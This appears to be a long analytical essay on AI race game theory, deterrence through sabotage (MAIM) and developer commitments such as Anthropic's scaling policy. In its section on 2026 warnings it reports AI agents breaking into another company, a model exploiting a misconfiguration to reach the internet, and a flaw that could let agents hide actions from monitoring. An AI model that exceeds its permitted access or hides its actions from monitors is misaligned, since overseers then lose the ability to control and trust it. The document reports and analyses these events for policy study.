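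The attacks also change the next hedger's incentives. If open progress invites bombing and a negotiated limit may not last, a government that fears attack could decide to hide its plants and finish a weapon before anyone knows. It would gain no leverage while the work stayed secret, and its rivals would not learn of it in time to offer a bargain.

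## Does a greater shared catastrophe slow a race to build advanced AI?

Many AI researchers fear that a sufficiently capable AI system could endanger everyone, including its builder, whereas a nuclear weapon mainly endangers its owner's enemies. They mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most or all of the mental work that people do now, and superintelligence, which would do nearly all of it far better. Such a system would act on its own, and if its developers failed to give it the aims they intended (misalignment), they might be unable to stop or correct it. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading developers, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Experts disagree widely about how likely extinction is.

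A developer that hurries because it fears a rival raises the shared risk of catastrophe as a by-product of trying to win the race, not as a way to get a concession. Theorists disagree about whether developers would slow down as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

### If the rival will move anyway

A preemption race is a contest in which moving first wins most of the prize, so each side fears waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, draft, May 2026) models AGI as such a race between two states and concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when they deploy it.

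Let V be the value of AGI to the state that deploys it first, I the cost of deploying it, and π the chance that it is safe. If it is not safe, each state suffers harm D. Suppose the winner takes the whole prize. The leader then expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. The follower wins nothing, but a misaligned system harms it just as much, so it expects −(1 − π)D. Leading is better than following if

πV − (1 − π)D − I > −(1 − π)D

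The expected loss from ruin is the same on both sides of the inequality, so it cancels out. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". The condition for deploying is then V > I/π, where V is the value of AGI to the state. With I = 1 and π = 0.5, a state deploys if V is greater than 2, whether its loss from ruin would be 10 or 100.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff of the kind that Powell modelled. There π is the chance that a first strike destroys the opponent's weapons, and D is the harm from retaliation if it does not. A state that holds back keeps the peace, which is worth 0, so striking pays only if the gain exceeds

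V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π

With the same I and π, this threshold rises from 12 when D is 10 to 102 when D is 100, so more destructive retaliation makes a first strike less attractive.

The nuclear formula also gives the value at which a state with no rival would deploy AGI. If D, the harm from the catastrophe, is 10, that value is 12, whereas two racing states deploy at anything above 2. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 6, the leader expects to lose 3 and the follower 5, while both would get 0 if nobody deployed. Each would still rather lead than follow. Raising D to 100 moves the top of the region to 102 but leaves the bottom at 2, so a worse catastrophe makes the race more harmful without delaying it.

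A greater danger can even speed up the race if a state thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. The ruin terms then no longer cancel, and the threshold becomes

[I − D(π_self − π_rival)]/π_self

If a state thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 45 per cent chance, the threshold falls from 2 to 1 when D is 10. When D is 100, the threshold is negative, so the state would deploy a system worth nothing to it to keep its rival from deploying first. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". He thinks it helps to explain why several company leaders who warn about AI also say they must stay at the front. Two rivals can each believe that their own system is more likely to be safe, although at least one of them must be wrong.

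### If the rival might hold back

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, starts from a different comparison, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. The post quotes an advocate of racing who thinks the AI race fits this description: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

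In the post's model, nothing happens if both sides pause. A side that builds while the other pauses wins W if its system is safe, and suffers D if the system causes doom, which has probability p. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − p)W − pD. This is less than the 0 it would get by pausing if

p > W/(W + D)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Each side then prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, but would build if it expected the other to build. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who will go after a stag together if each trusts the others to join in, but will otherwise chase rabbits alone.

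In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion from the premises of people who want the United States to race. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A rival that believed this might attack the project's data centres before the system was finished. A system able to defeat great powers would also be disastrous if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own democracy.

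In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. They therefore argue that inspection need not be perfect. That conclusion depends on how much worse the race is than mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, a state would need to think there was more than a one in two chance that its rival would hold back.

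Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state races. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds one, although doing so may destroy humanity. If inspections cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent, the United States would hold back. Katzke and Futerman expect cheating to be visible because training a superintelligence would take enormous data centres, though they admit that spreading the work over many sites could make it harder to detect.

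Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, allow for either outcome. Two countries choose between a cautious and an accelerated programme, and one of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. When both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first, but a cautious country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, x. Accelerating alone therefore pays if

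(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so that accelerating alone adds 16 to a country's expected prize. If c is 10, both countries accelerate, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, neither wants to accelerate first, so mutual caution is stable.

### What the disagreement comes down to

In all these models, the catastrophe term does not affect the choice of a country whose rival is certain to race. In the RAND model, such a country bears c whatever it does, so c drops out of its choice, as do D in Tan's model and the doom term in the August post. The models differ in whether a country must expect its rival to race. Tan says that RAND's model describes the time before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way, in which each side takes its rival's acceleration for granted.

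Both cases fit into one formula. Let b be the chance that the rival deploys if this side waits. Waiting then has an expected cost of b(1 − π)D, and a side that is sure to lead if it moves should deploy only if V is above

[I + (1 − b)(1 − π)D]/π

With I = 1 and π = 0.5 as before, the thresholds are:

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway (b) | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 102 |
| 50% | 7 | 52 |
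| 90% | 3 | 12 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 |

The first row represents Tan's nuclear standoff and the last represents his AI race. The severity of the catastrophe cancels out completely only in the last row. Even if the rival is 90 per cent likely to deploy, making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the threshold fourfold. Tan's result is therefore correct for a state that is certain its rival will deploy, but with even a small doubt, the severity of the catastrophe affects the decision again.

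That doubt is harder to sustain with more rivals. If four rivals each have an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, there is still a 34 per cent chance that at least one will deploy. Tan is right that the cancellation still holds with more players, but it matters more that any one of them can ruin an agreement.

He also assumes that waiting does not make the rival's system safer. In his model, safety improves with research time, and a rival that no longer feared losing might spend longer on research. Suppose the rival's chance of building a safe system then rose to 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a state that rushed. By the saviour formula, the threshold is 4 when D is 10 and 22 when D is 100, so a greater catastrophe now favours waiting, even though the rival is certain to deploy.

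An agreement to be cautious that holds while AGI seems distant may also fail when it seems near. In a second version of the RAND model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn smaller returns from their AI programmes until it does. With the figures above and c at 10, accelerating alone is worth an extra 6 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable as long as it earns about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, caution has to earn 6 more per round.

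*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, begins with a game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game and adding new weapons or preemptive strikes makes matters worse. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding existential and other risks that accumulate over time. In that model, as in the August post, a larger shared danger can help.

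### The warnings of 2026

Tan predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, and that it might speed up the race among developers who trust their own safety work most. Others expect such a disaster to make developers more cautious. The summer of 2026 provides a partial test of these predictions.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters until it had checked each kind of work. It also suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold after that. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training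 run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the tighter security caused significant costs and delays, and the new monitoring required about 20 per cent more computing power for the work it covered.

OpenAI's rivals had not agreed to slow down with it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's pause with Meta's decision to press on. In August, however, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading developers seemed "sort of paused", and compared the moment to a motor race under a caution flag.

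In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. Later that month the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that a review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

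New models then arrived quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagships between November 9 and 18. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala counted 44 major models since January, 12 of them released by those three companies and Meta in the six weeks to November 18. That is two a week, up from about 0.8 a week earlier in the year. The count includes small, cheap models and is weak evidence of how fast the most advanced systems are improving, but it gives no sign of a lasting slowdown.

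By Tan's own formula, an escape by AI agents should cause some delay, even though the short pauses and continuing race in this sequence seem to support his prediction. That prediction assumes that a warning changes only D, the harm from a catastrophe. An escape also gives states evidence about π, the chance that a system is safe, and π does not cancel out of the formula. If a state lowers its estimate of π from 0.5 to 0.25, its threshold for deploying doubles from 2 to 4, because it is now less likely to win anything by going first.

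OpenAI also had reasons to pause that its rivals did not share. Its agents had attacked another company, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any lawsuits, lost customers or official investigations would fall on OpenAI alone. Such private losses do not cancel in Tan's model either, and they would explain why OpenAI stopped long enough to repair its security and then carried on.

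Anthropic's later delay is harder to reconcile with the model. In an essay of November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off the first and largest stage of training its next AI model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects.

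Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date, and that the company's products kept arriving on schedule. It still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow it relative to its competitors. If so, the company accepted a real disadvantage in the race, though perhaps one too small to make it lose.

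None of these events tests Tan's central case. The companies were selling products in a shared market, and a delay of a few weeks did not give any of them control of the world. A developer that expected to win or lose everything within a month might behave very differently. It is also impossible to tell how many models would have appeared without the incidents.

The August post's argument implies that a slowdown would last longer if developers could see that their rivals were also slowing. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, had changed over time. It asked others to do the same and proposed using the measure to pace development. Such self-published figures would provide only weak assurance unless outsiders could check them.

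### Making the leader pay, or share

Tan thinks voluntary pauses will fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. The first of his two proposals for changing them is liability that falls on the leader alone. Before deploying AGI, a developer would have to put money in escrow or a catastrophe bond, and would forfeit the money if it deployed the system without an independent safety certificate. The money has to be committed in advance because nobody would be left to collect a penalty after human extinction.

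A penalty of P raises the threshold from I/π to [I + (1 − π)P]/π. A planner who counted the harm to both states would deploy only if AGI were worth more than [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π, which is 22 in the example with D at 10. To match the planner's threshold, P should be 2D, or 20.

In Tan's formula, a developer pays the penalty only if its system proves misaligned, but under the scheme he describes, a developer that deploys without a certificate loses the money whether or not the system is misaligned. Because that loss is certain, the penalty can be smaller. In the example, a penalty of 10 would be enough to raise the threshold for uncertified deployment to 22.

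Tan concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. He considers the rule more useful for disasters that people would survive, and points out that a smaller deposit would still cause some delay. A developer that expected to dominate the world might also accept losing the deposit. No regulator has authority over both the United States and China, and even within one country, the scheme would need a safety test reliable enough to justify the certificate.

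The second remedy is to share the prize. If the follower receives a share S of the value of a safe AGI, the threshold becomes I/[(1 − 2S)π]. In the example, a quarter share raises the threshold only from 2 to 4. The follower must receive about 45 per cent for it to reach the planner's threshold of 22. If D is 100, matching the planner's threshold requires a share of 49.5 per cent. The shares must be almost equal because even a modest advantage to the leader is a reason to hurry.

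Tan models such an arrangement on the windfall clause, a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for distributing very large profits from AI, and would combine it with monitoring. Monitoring alone could calm a race while each side saw that the other was far from finishing, but it could set off a sprint when one side saw that the other was close. A guaranteed share would give the side that was behind less reason to rush out an unsafe system.

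The winner would have to keep this promise after gaining the power to break it. Courts can enforce a contract signed by a company in their own country, but no court could compel a state with a decisive military advantage. Money is also easier to divide than control. In Tan's account, the follower most fears losing its sovereignty, which 45 per cent of the profits would not restore.

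## Could states use the danger of advanced AI as leverage on each other?

In the race models, each state accepts the danger of advanced AI because it wants to win. To use that danger as leverage, a state would have to offer to reduce it in exchange for something from its rival. It might threaten to keep racing until the rival concedes, stop just short of a dangerous system and bargain over whether to take the last step, or threaten to attack the rival's project.

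### Racing until the rival concedes

A government could threaten to keep building more capable AI, whatever the risk of losing control of it, until a rival opened its data centres to inspectors. The rival would easily believe the threat, because the government would have commercial and military reasons to continue anyway. Those same reasons would make it hard for the rival to believe that the government would stop even if the rival complied.

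The formula for the madman strategy, (p − q)D > k, applies here too. Suppose the rival puts the harm of an AI catastrophe, D, at 1,000 and the loss from conceding, k, at 10. If it expects a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe after refusing (p) and 1 per cent after conceding (q), the left side is 20, which is greater than k, so it should concede. If it expects the government to take the concession and keep racing anyway, both chances are 3 per cent, the left side is 0, and it should refuse.

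The rival must also believe in the danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no concrete evidence of it. A government that dismisses it will make no concessions to avert a loss of control. The racing government may instead be the one that doubts the danger. It could then frighten its rival without meaning to, a possibility Schelling noted.

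Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended a related plan in June 2024. He wanted the United States to compete hard for a lead in AI, give up part of the lead for safety if necessary, and use the lead to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States had superintelligence. Even if China did not attack, Washington would still have to intimidate Beijing into accepting the regime, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unbearable losses. The plan relies on superiority and is not brinkmanship, because the pressure on China would come from fear of American domination, which is not a danger that the two countries share.

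### Stopping one step short

A state could instead develop AI almost to the point where it becomes dangerous, then offer to stop there in return for a concession. This would resemble nuclear latency, with fully automated AI research in place of the bomb. Once AI systems can design their successors without human help, progress might accelerate sharply. Hendrycks, whose work on deterrence is discussed below, calls this an "intelligence recursion".

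The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that the last step would be long enough to bargain over. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that very little may separate an acceptable use of AI, such as writing software, from one that gives its owner a decisive military advantage. Training a model to program better will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and further training or better tools can later extend its abilities. A state might therefore not know where its own AI development had stopped, and would struggle to show this to its rival.

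The length of the last step matters a great deal. Suppose a rival needs four weeks to notice that the step has begun and another four to respond. The rival can wait if the step takes a year, but if it takes six weeks, the rival must act before it begins. In that case, a state that advances to the edge to bargain may be attacked for it.

Abecassis takes seriously the view that a recursion could run too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so neither estimate rests on direct evidence.

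A rival may also be able to copy an AI system, which makes it a weaker bargaining chip than a stock of plutonium. In an April 2025 article, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney judged that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A rival with its own copy has less reason to make concessions in return for the original owner's restraint. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, which would make one state's promise to stop worth less each year.

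If inspectors monitored it closely, a state could still meet all four conditions for leverage. Its open progress would raise the danger, the inspectors would let its rival see this, and the state would offer to halt in return for something it wanted. But the rival might ask for inspections before conceding anything, and the inspectors might reveal enough to help the rival catch up.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

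In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) proposed a way to deter states from pursuing superintelligence. They reasoned that a state with sole control of such a system could threaten the survival of every other state, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger them all. Rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case. They named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

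Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's "destabilizing" AI projects. In Hendrycks's main example, the trigger would be a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The response would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on the project, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to back down before the conflict escalates.

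The proposal works only if each side can see and damage the other's projects. Under it, governments would therefore discuss what would provoke an attack, explain how they would escalate, allow some verification, and avoid fortifying their projects in ways that look like preparing to seek dominance.

MAIM comes closer to brinkmanship than the other two threats. An attack on a nuclear-armed rival raises the chance of a war that would devastate both sides. If the threatening state has explained how it would escalate, the rival can see this danger and can lower it by stopping its AI project, which is what the threatening state wants. However, the shared danger that gives the threat its force is war, while the danger the threatening state is trying to reduce comes from AI.

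The lower steps of the ladder may not rely on a shared danger. If covert interference ruins a project at little risk of war, the attacker does not need to bargain. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme, which in June 2025 included air strikes on its enrichment plants. But unlike the United States and China, Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

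### What a threat of sabotage adds

Researchers at RAND pointed out that a state that halts its AI project to avoid sabotage loses the project, which is about what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded. So the state may as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

A simple calculation shows how much this objection matters. Let V be what the project is worth if it survives, s the chance that an attack destroys it, and L any further harm that a successful attack brings, such as wasted money or a wider war. If stopping is worth 0, continuing pays as long as

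s < V/(V + L)

With V at 1 and L at 0, the state should continue unless destruction is certain. It should stop once the chance of destruction passes 80 per cent if L is 0.25, or 10 per cent if L is 9. Sabotage that harms only the project must therefore be very reliable to deter anyone, whereas a threat that also risks war can deter with a much smaller chance of success.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would be so reliable. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier version of a model if someone tampers with it, and attacks on hardware would have to reach equipment spread over many sites. Abecassis thinks interference would probably delay a project but not prevent it. To deter a state that thinks its survival is at stake, the attacker would have to threaten broader punishment, with a much greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

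Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are currently very vulnerable because they depend on huge data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with lax security. They also argue that MAIM can succeed without stopping a rival from racing. The rival must still spend time and money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it may choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignores repeated warnings, it also reveals how determined it is. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but it does less to show that threats of sabotage could prevent one.

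### Would a state carry out the attack?

A government that threatens to attack a rival's data centre must expect a threat in return. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders could decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Washington could also strengthen its defences and commit itself in advance to massive retaliation. If Beijing had meanwhile committed itself to sabotage, neither government could back down, which in the game of Chicken leads to the worst outcome for both.

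*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND analyst, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The analyst also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines the conditions that might tempt a state to attack before a rival gains too much power. The AI research newsletter Import AI summarised the paper's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

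A state's decision to attack a rival can depend on how likely it thinks the rival is to dominate it. As an invented example, suppose a state puts the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm of a nuclear war at 300. Attacking would halve the chance of domination but carry a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, an expected harm of 15. If the state thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of being dominated, attacking reduces the expected harm from domination by 20 and is worth the risk. If it thinks the chance is 20 per cent, the reduction is only 10, and attacking is not worth the risk.

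Superintelligence may not bring domination. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not let a state destroy all of a prepared opponent's nuclear weapons or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such a plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. But Karl Mueller of RAND emphasises in the same collection that leaders act on what they expect. A government that wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail may still attack.

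Frelinger and Mueller (2026) therefore suggest in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advances, regardless of who is ahead. In the example above, such preparation would reduce the harm from 100 and so weaken the reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues agree with Burdette and Demelash that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research. They make an exception for a rival whose AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a state might do so again to avoid being permanently overtaken. The danger is greater because Taiwan, which China claims, produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

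### When would the attack come?

A nuclear launch is obvious, but AI research advances in small steps. MIRI observes that a state could automate a little more of its research each month without giving its rival a clear reason to attack, as do Wildeford and Delaney. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested that threshold by disabling the American power grid.

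The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. An attack on the grid would be a sudden break with normal behaviour and bring the attacker little benefit in peacetime, whereas developers earn money from each small advance in AI and governments regard the work as legitimate. An unclear limit may therefore discourage a large leap but do little to slow small advances.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who attacked it, because the risk of losing a project can deter by itself. That is true if the threat only has to make the project less likely to succeed. If the attacker wants a concession, the victim needs to know whose demand to meet and whether the interference would then stop. A developer that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary technical fault will repair it. Nixon's nuclear alert failed for a similar reason, because a Soviet analyst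 who noticed it could not have known what Nixon wanted.

Delaney's later review, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025), estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. The estimate assumes that the United States is ahead, and it multiplies three probabilities: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then attack American AI projects effectively, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down after such an attack.

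This result does not quite fit his definitions. He counted a Chinese attack as effective only if it delayed American AI development by at least six months, so the chance of such a delay from attacks alone is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. The 25 per cent figure is the chance that the United States also backs down. The inputs are one analyst's judgments, and modest changes to them noticeably change the final figure. It would be 12.5 per cent if all three inputs were 50 per cent, and 51 per cent if they were 80 per cent.

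### Sabotage below the level of war

If both governments are confident that a small attack will not lead to nuclear war, they may sabotage each other often, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. Abecassis reports that in two role-playing exercises about the development of superintelligence, players commonly had the United States and China covertly sabotage each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he had not seen any attack, even a physical one, halt AI development. He called his experience a limited sample, and players do not face the political risks of ordering a real cyberattack.

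The pattern would resemble Kapur's account of Pakistan more than Snyder's original paradox. The state that is behind in AI has the most to gain from interference, and the leading state's fear of nuclear war protects that state from a large retaliation. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because it cannot otherwise compete. Atwell and Logan found that pairs of nuclear states engage in more indirect conflict, including cyber operations, which also makes a campaign of interference plausible.

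Small risks would add up over a long sabotage campaign. Suppose sabotage slows both countries by a fifth, so that neither gains on the other and a project due to take 24 months takes 30. If each country attacks the other once a month and every attack has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a war, the chance of war over the 30 months is about 26 per cent.

Frequent sabotage would also weaken the threat behind MAIM, which depends on the rival's fear that a small attack will lead to a larger one. After a dozen attacks with no serious consequences, the rival may come to see them as routine. Western governments similarly grew less cautious as they crossed one Russian red line after another. The rival also has less reason to stop its project if the sabotage will continue anyway.

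Secrecy creates another danger in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. Each side might then expect to win.

### Would a faster race be safer?

In her chapter of the RAND collection, Kreps argues that the long period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. States can count a rival's missiles but cannot easily see what is in its software and data, so they may assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during their early crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Powell's models give her some support, since in them danger is greatest when it is hardest to judge which side is more resolute.

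Kreps concludes that moving quickly and openly to AGI could be safer than a slow, secretive approach. Governments could let others follow their progress by releasing test results and disclosing how much computing power they use, without having to publish their code. She also hopes that AGI, once built, would reduce misunderstandings by helping leaders predict how an opponent would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

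Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is dangerous. Competition leads developers to cut corners, and he notes that they had shortened external testing before release from months in some earlier cases to days or weeks. The leading companies' policies allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do.

Moving faster reduces the total risk only if it doesn't raise the annual risk too much. With a 5 per cent chance of a disastrous crisis each year, the chance over twenty years is about 64 per cent. If racing halves the time to ten years but doubles the annual risk to 10 per cent, the chance over those ten years is about 65 per cent. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that AI would do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is right, racing could shorten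 the wait by much less.

Kreps's argument also depends on states being open about their progress, which a race tends to discourage. She acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress could fall behind one that hides it. Rendall and colleagues count secrecy among several reasons not to race. They argue that the United States might lose, provoke a war or lose control of the system it was trying to build. They do not think China is clearly racing to superintelligence, but an American race to build it could persuade China to start.

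### What governments say and do

American leaders mostly speak about AI as a prize. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote a *New York Times* report of September 14, 2026, in which President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

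American policy has been less consistent than these statements. The government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but it later allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. A government certain that the winner would dominate the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means to compete.

Chinese leaders have put more emphasis on control and cooperation. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said of AI that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Such statements do not show that China would hold back if it could take the lead. In 2017 its government set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and a country that is behind has an obvious reason to ask the one ahead to slow down.

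As of late 2026, no government appears to have openly threatened to cause or risk an AI catastrophe unless another gave way. In April 2025, Abecassis asked why states were not already using threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop a rival's AI progress. Export controls put pressure on China by denying it chips, not by making a catastrophe more likely. A private threat or successful secret sabotage might leave no public record, so the absence of a known case does not prove that none has occurred.

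An open threat would be awkward because a government would have to tell its own citizens and allies that its AI programme might kill them, and that it was willing to continue anyway to gain a concession. Trump has done nearly the opposite by playing down the need for a slowdown, so the risk from American AI development looks like a by-product of trying to win.

A government's treatment of safety research might show that it had started using the danger of AI as leverage. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want states to share methods for controlling AI in the same way, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. A government that used this danger as leverage would have a reason to withhold such methods until its rival gave something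 in return.

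## Could AI developers use it as leverage on rivals or governments?

AI companies decide for themselves how carefully to build and test their systems, so a developer could threaten to be careless unless a rival or a government gave it something. But developers also talk about catastrophe for other reasons, and their statements fall into four kinds. The examples here are invented:

| Kind of statement | Example |
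|---|---|
| Warning | "Our technology could kill everyone." |
| Claim that serves marketing or lobbying | "It is so dangerous that only experienced companies like ours should have a licence to build it." |
| Conditional safety commitment | "We will delay our next model if our competitors delay theirs." |
| Threat | "We will train it without safeguards unless you drop this law." |

A developer's warning about AI risk may be sincere and correct and still help the company win customers or favourable laws. A developer makes a threat when it maintains the danger to get something in return for reducing it.

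### Anthropic's promise to delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. This commitment did not depend on what its rivals did. In version 3.0, a rewritten policy released on February 24, Anthropic (2026) separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

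Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic will consider its models highly capable if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research.

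If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will do so only while it believes it has a significant lead.

If the developer has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it can do so.

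The third commitment is weaker. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of this requires a delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. Such a race is quite likely, because the leading American companies are close together. The second commitment also lapses if a single competitor falls short. If five competitors each have an 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all of them do is about 33 per cent. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this leaves the decision open.

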